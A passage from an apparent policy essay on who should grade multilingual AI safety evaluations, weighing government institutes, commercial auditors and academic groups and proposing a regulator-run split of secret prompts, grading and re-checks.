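Government institutes have no clients to lose, and a legislature can give them the power to demand access. They have also worked together to grade answers in many languages. But no government institute specialises in Quechua, and a government may neglect the languages of its minorities. Some governments might also want graders to count criticism of the government as unsafe. A regulator should therefore publish the grading rules and let outsiders see a sample of the verdicts.

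Commercial auditors are used to confidential records and deadlines. They could confirm that the developer tested the same model it released, that it published every official result, and that the numbers in the table match the records. The DSA audits give little reason to trust auditors with more than that while the developer picks and pays them. Few accounting firms are likely to have staff who can judge medical advice in Khmer, so they would have to hire the same native speakers as everyone else.

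University and civil-society groups are the most likely to have those speakers. For example, a small academic team built the Albanian safety test. But these groups often lack steady funding, and some rely on AI companies for grants or free access to models. A university that could lose a grant by publishing a bad result has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor in Gujarat. Campaign groups may have the opposite bias, because alarming results help them attract attention and donations.

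The most sensible arrangement would split the work. The regulator, or a government institute acting for it, would hold the secret prompts, collect fees from developers and assign the evaluators. University and civil-society groups would grade the answers, and a second group would re-check some of them. Commercial auditors would check the paperwork, and the regulator would choose and pay them too.

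Random assignment needs at least two qualified groups per language, and many languages won't have them. If only one group can grade Quechua, the developer will know in advance who its evaluator is, but it still shouldn't choose or pay that group. For the re-checks, the regulator could ask speakers in another country, such as Bolivia, to grade a sample of the answers that a Peruvian university had already graded. Some of their disagreements would come from differences between varieties of Quechua, so the regulator would have to ask both groups to explain their verdicts before accusing either of carelessness.
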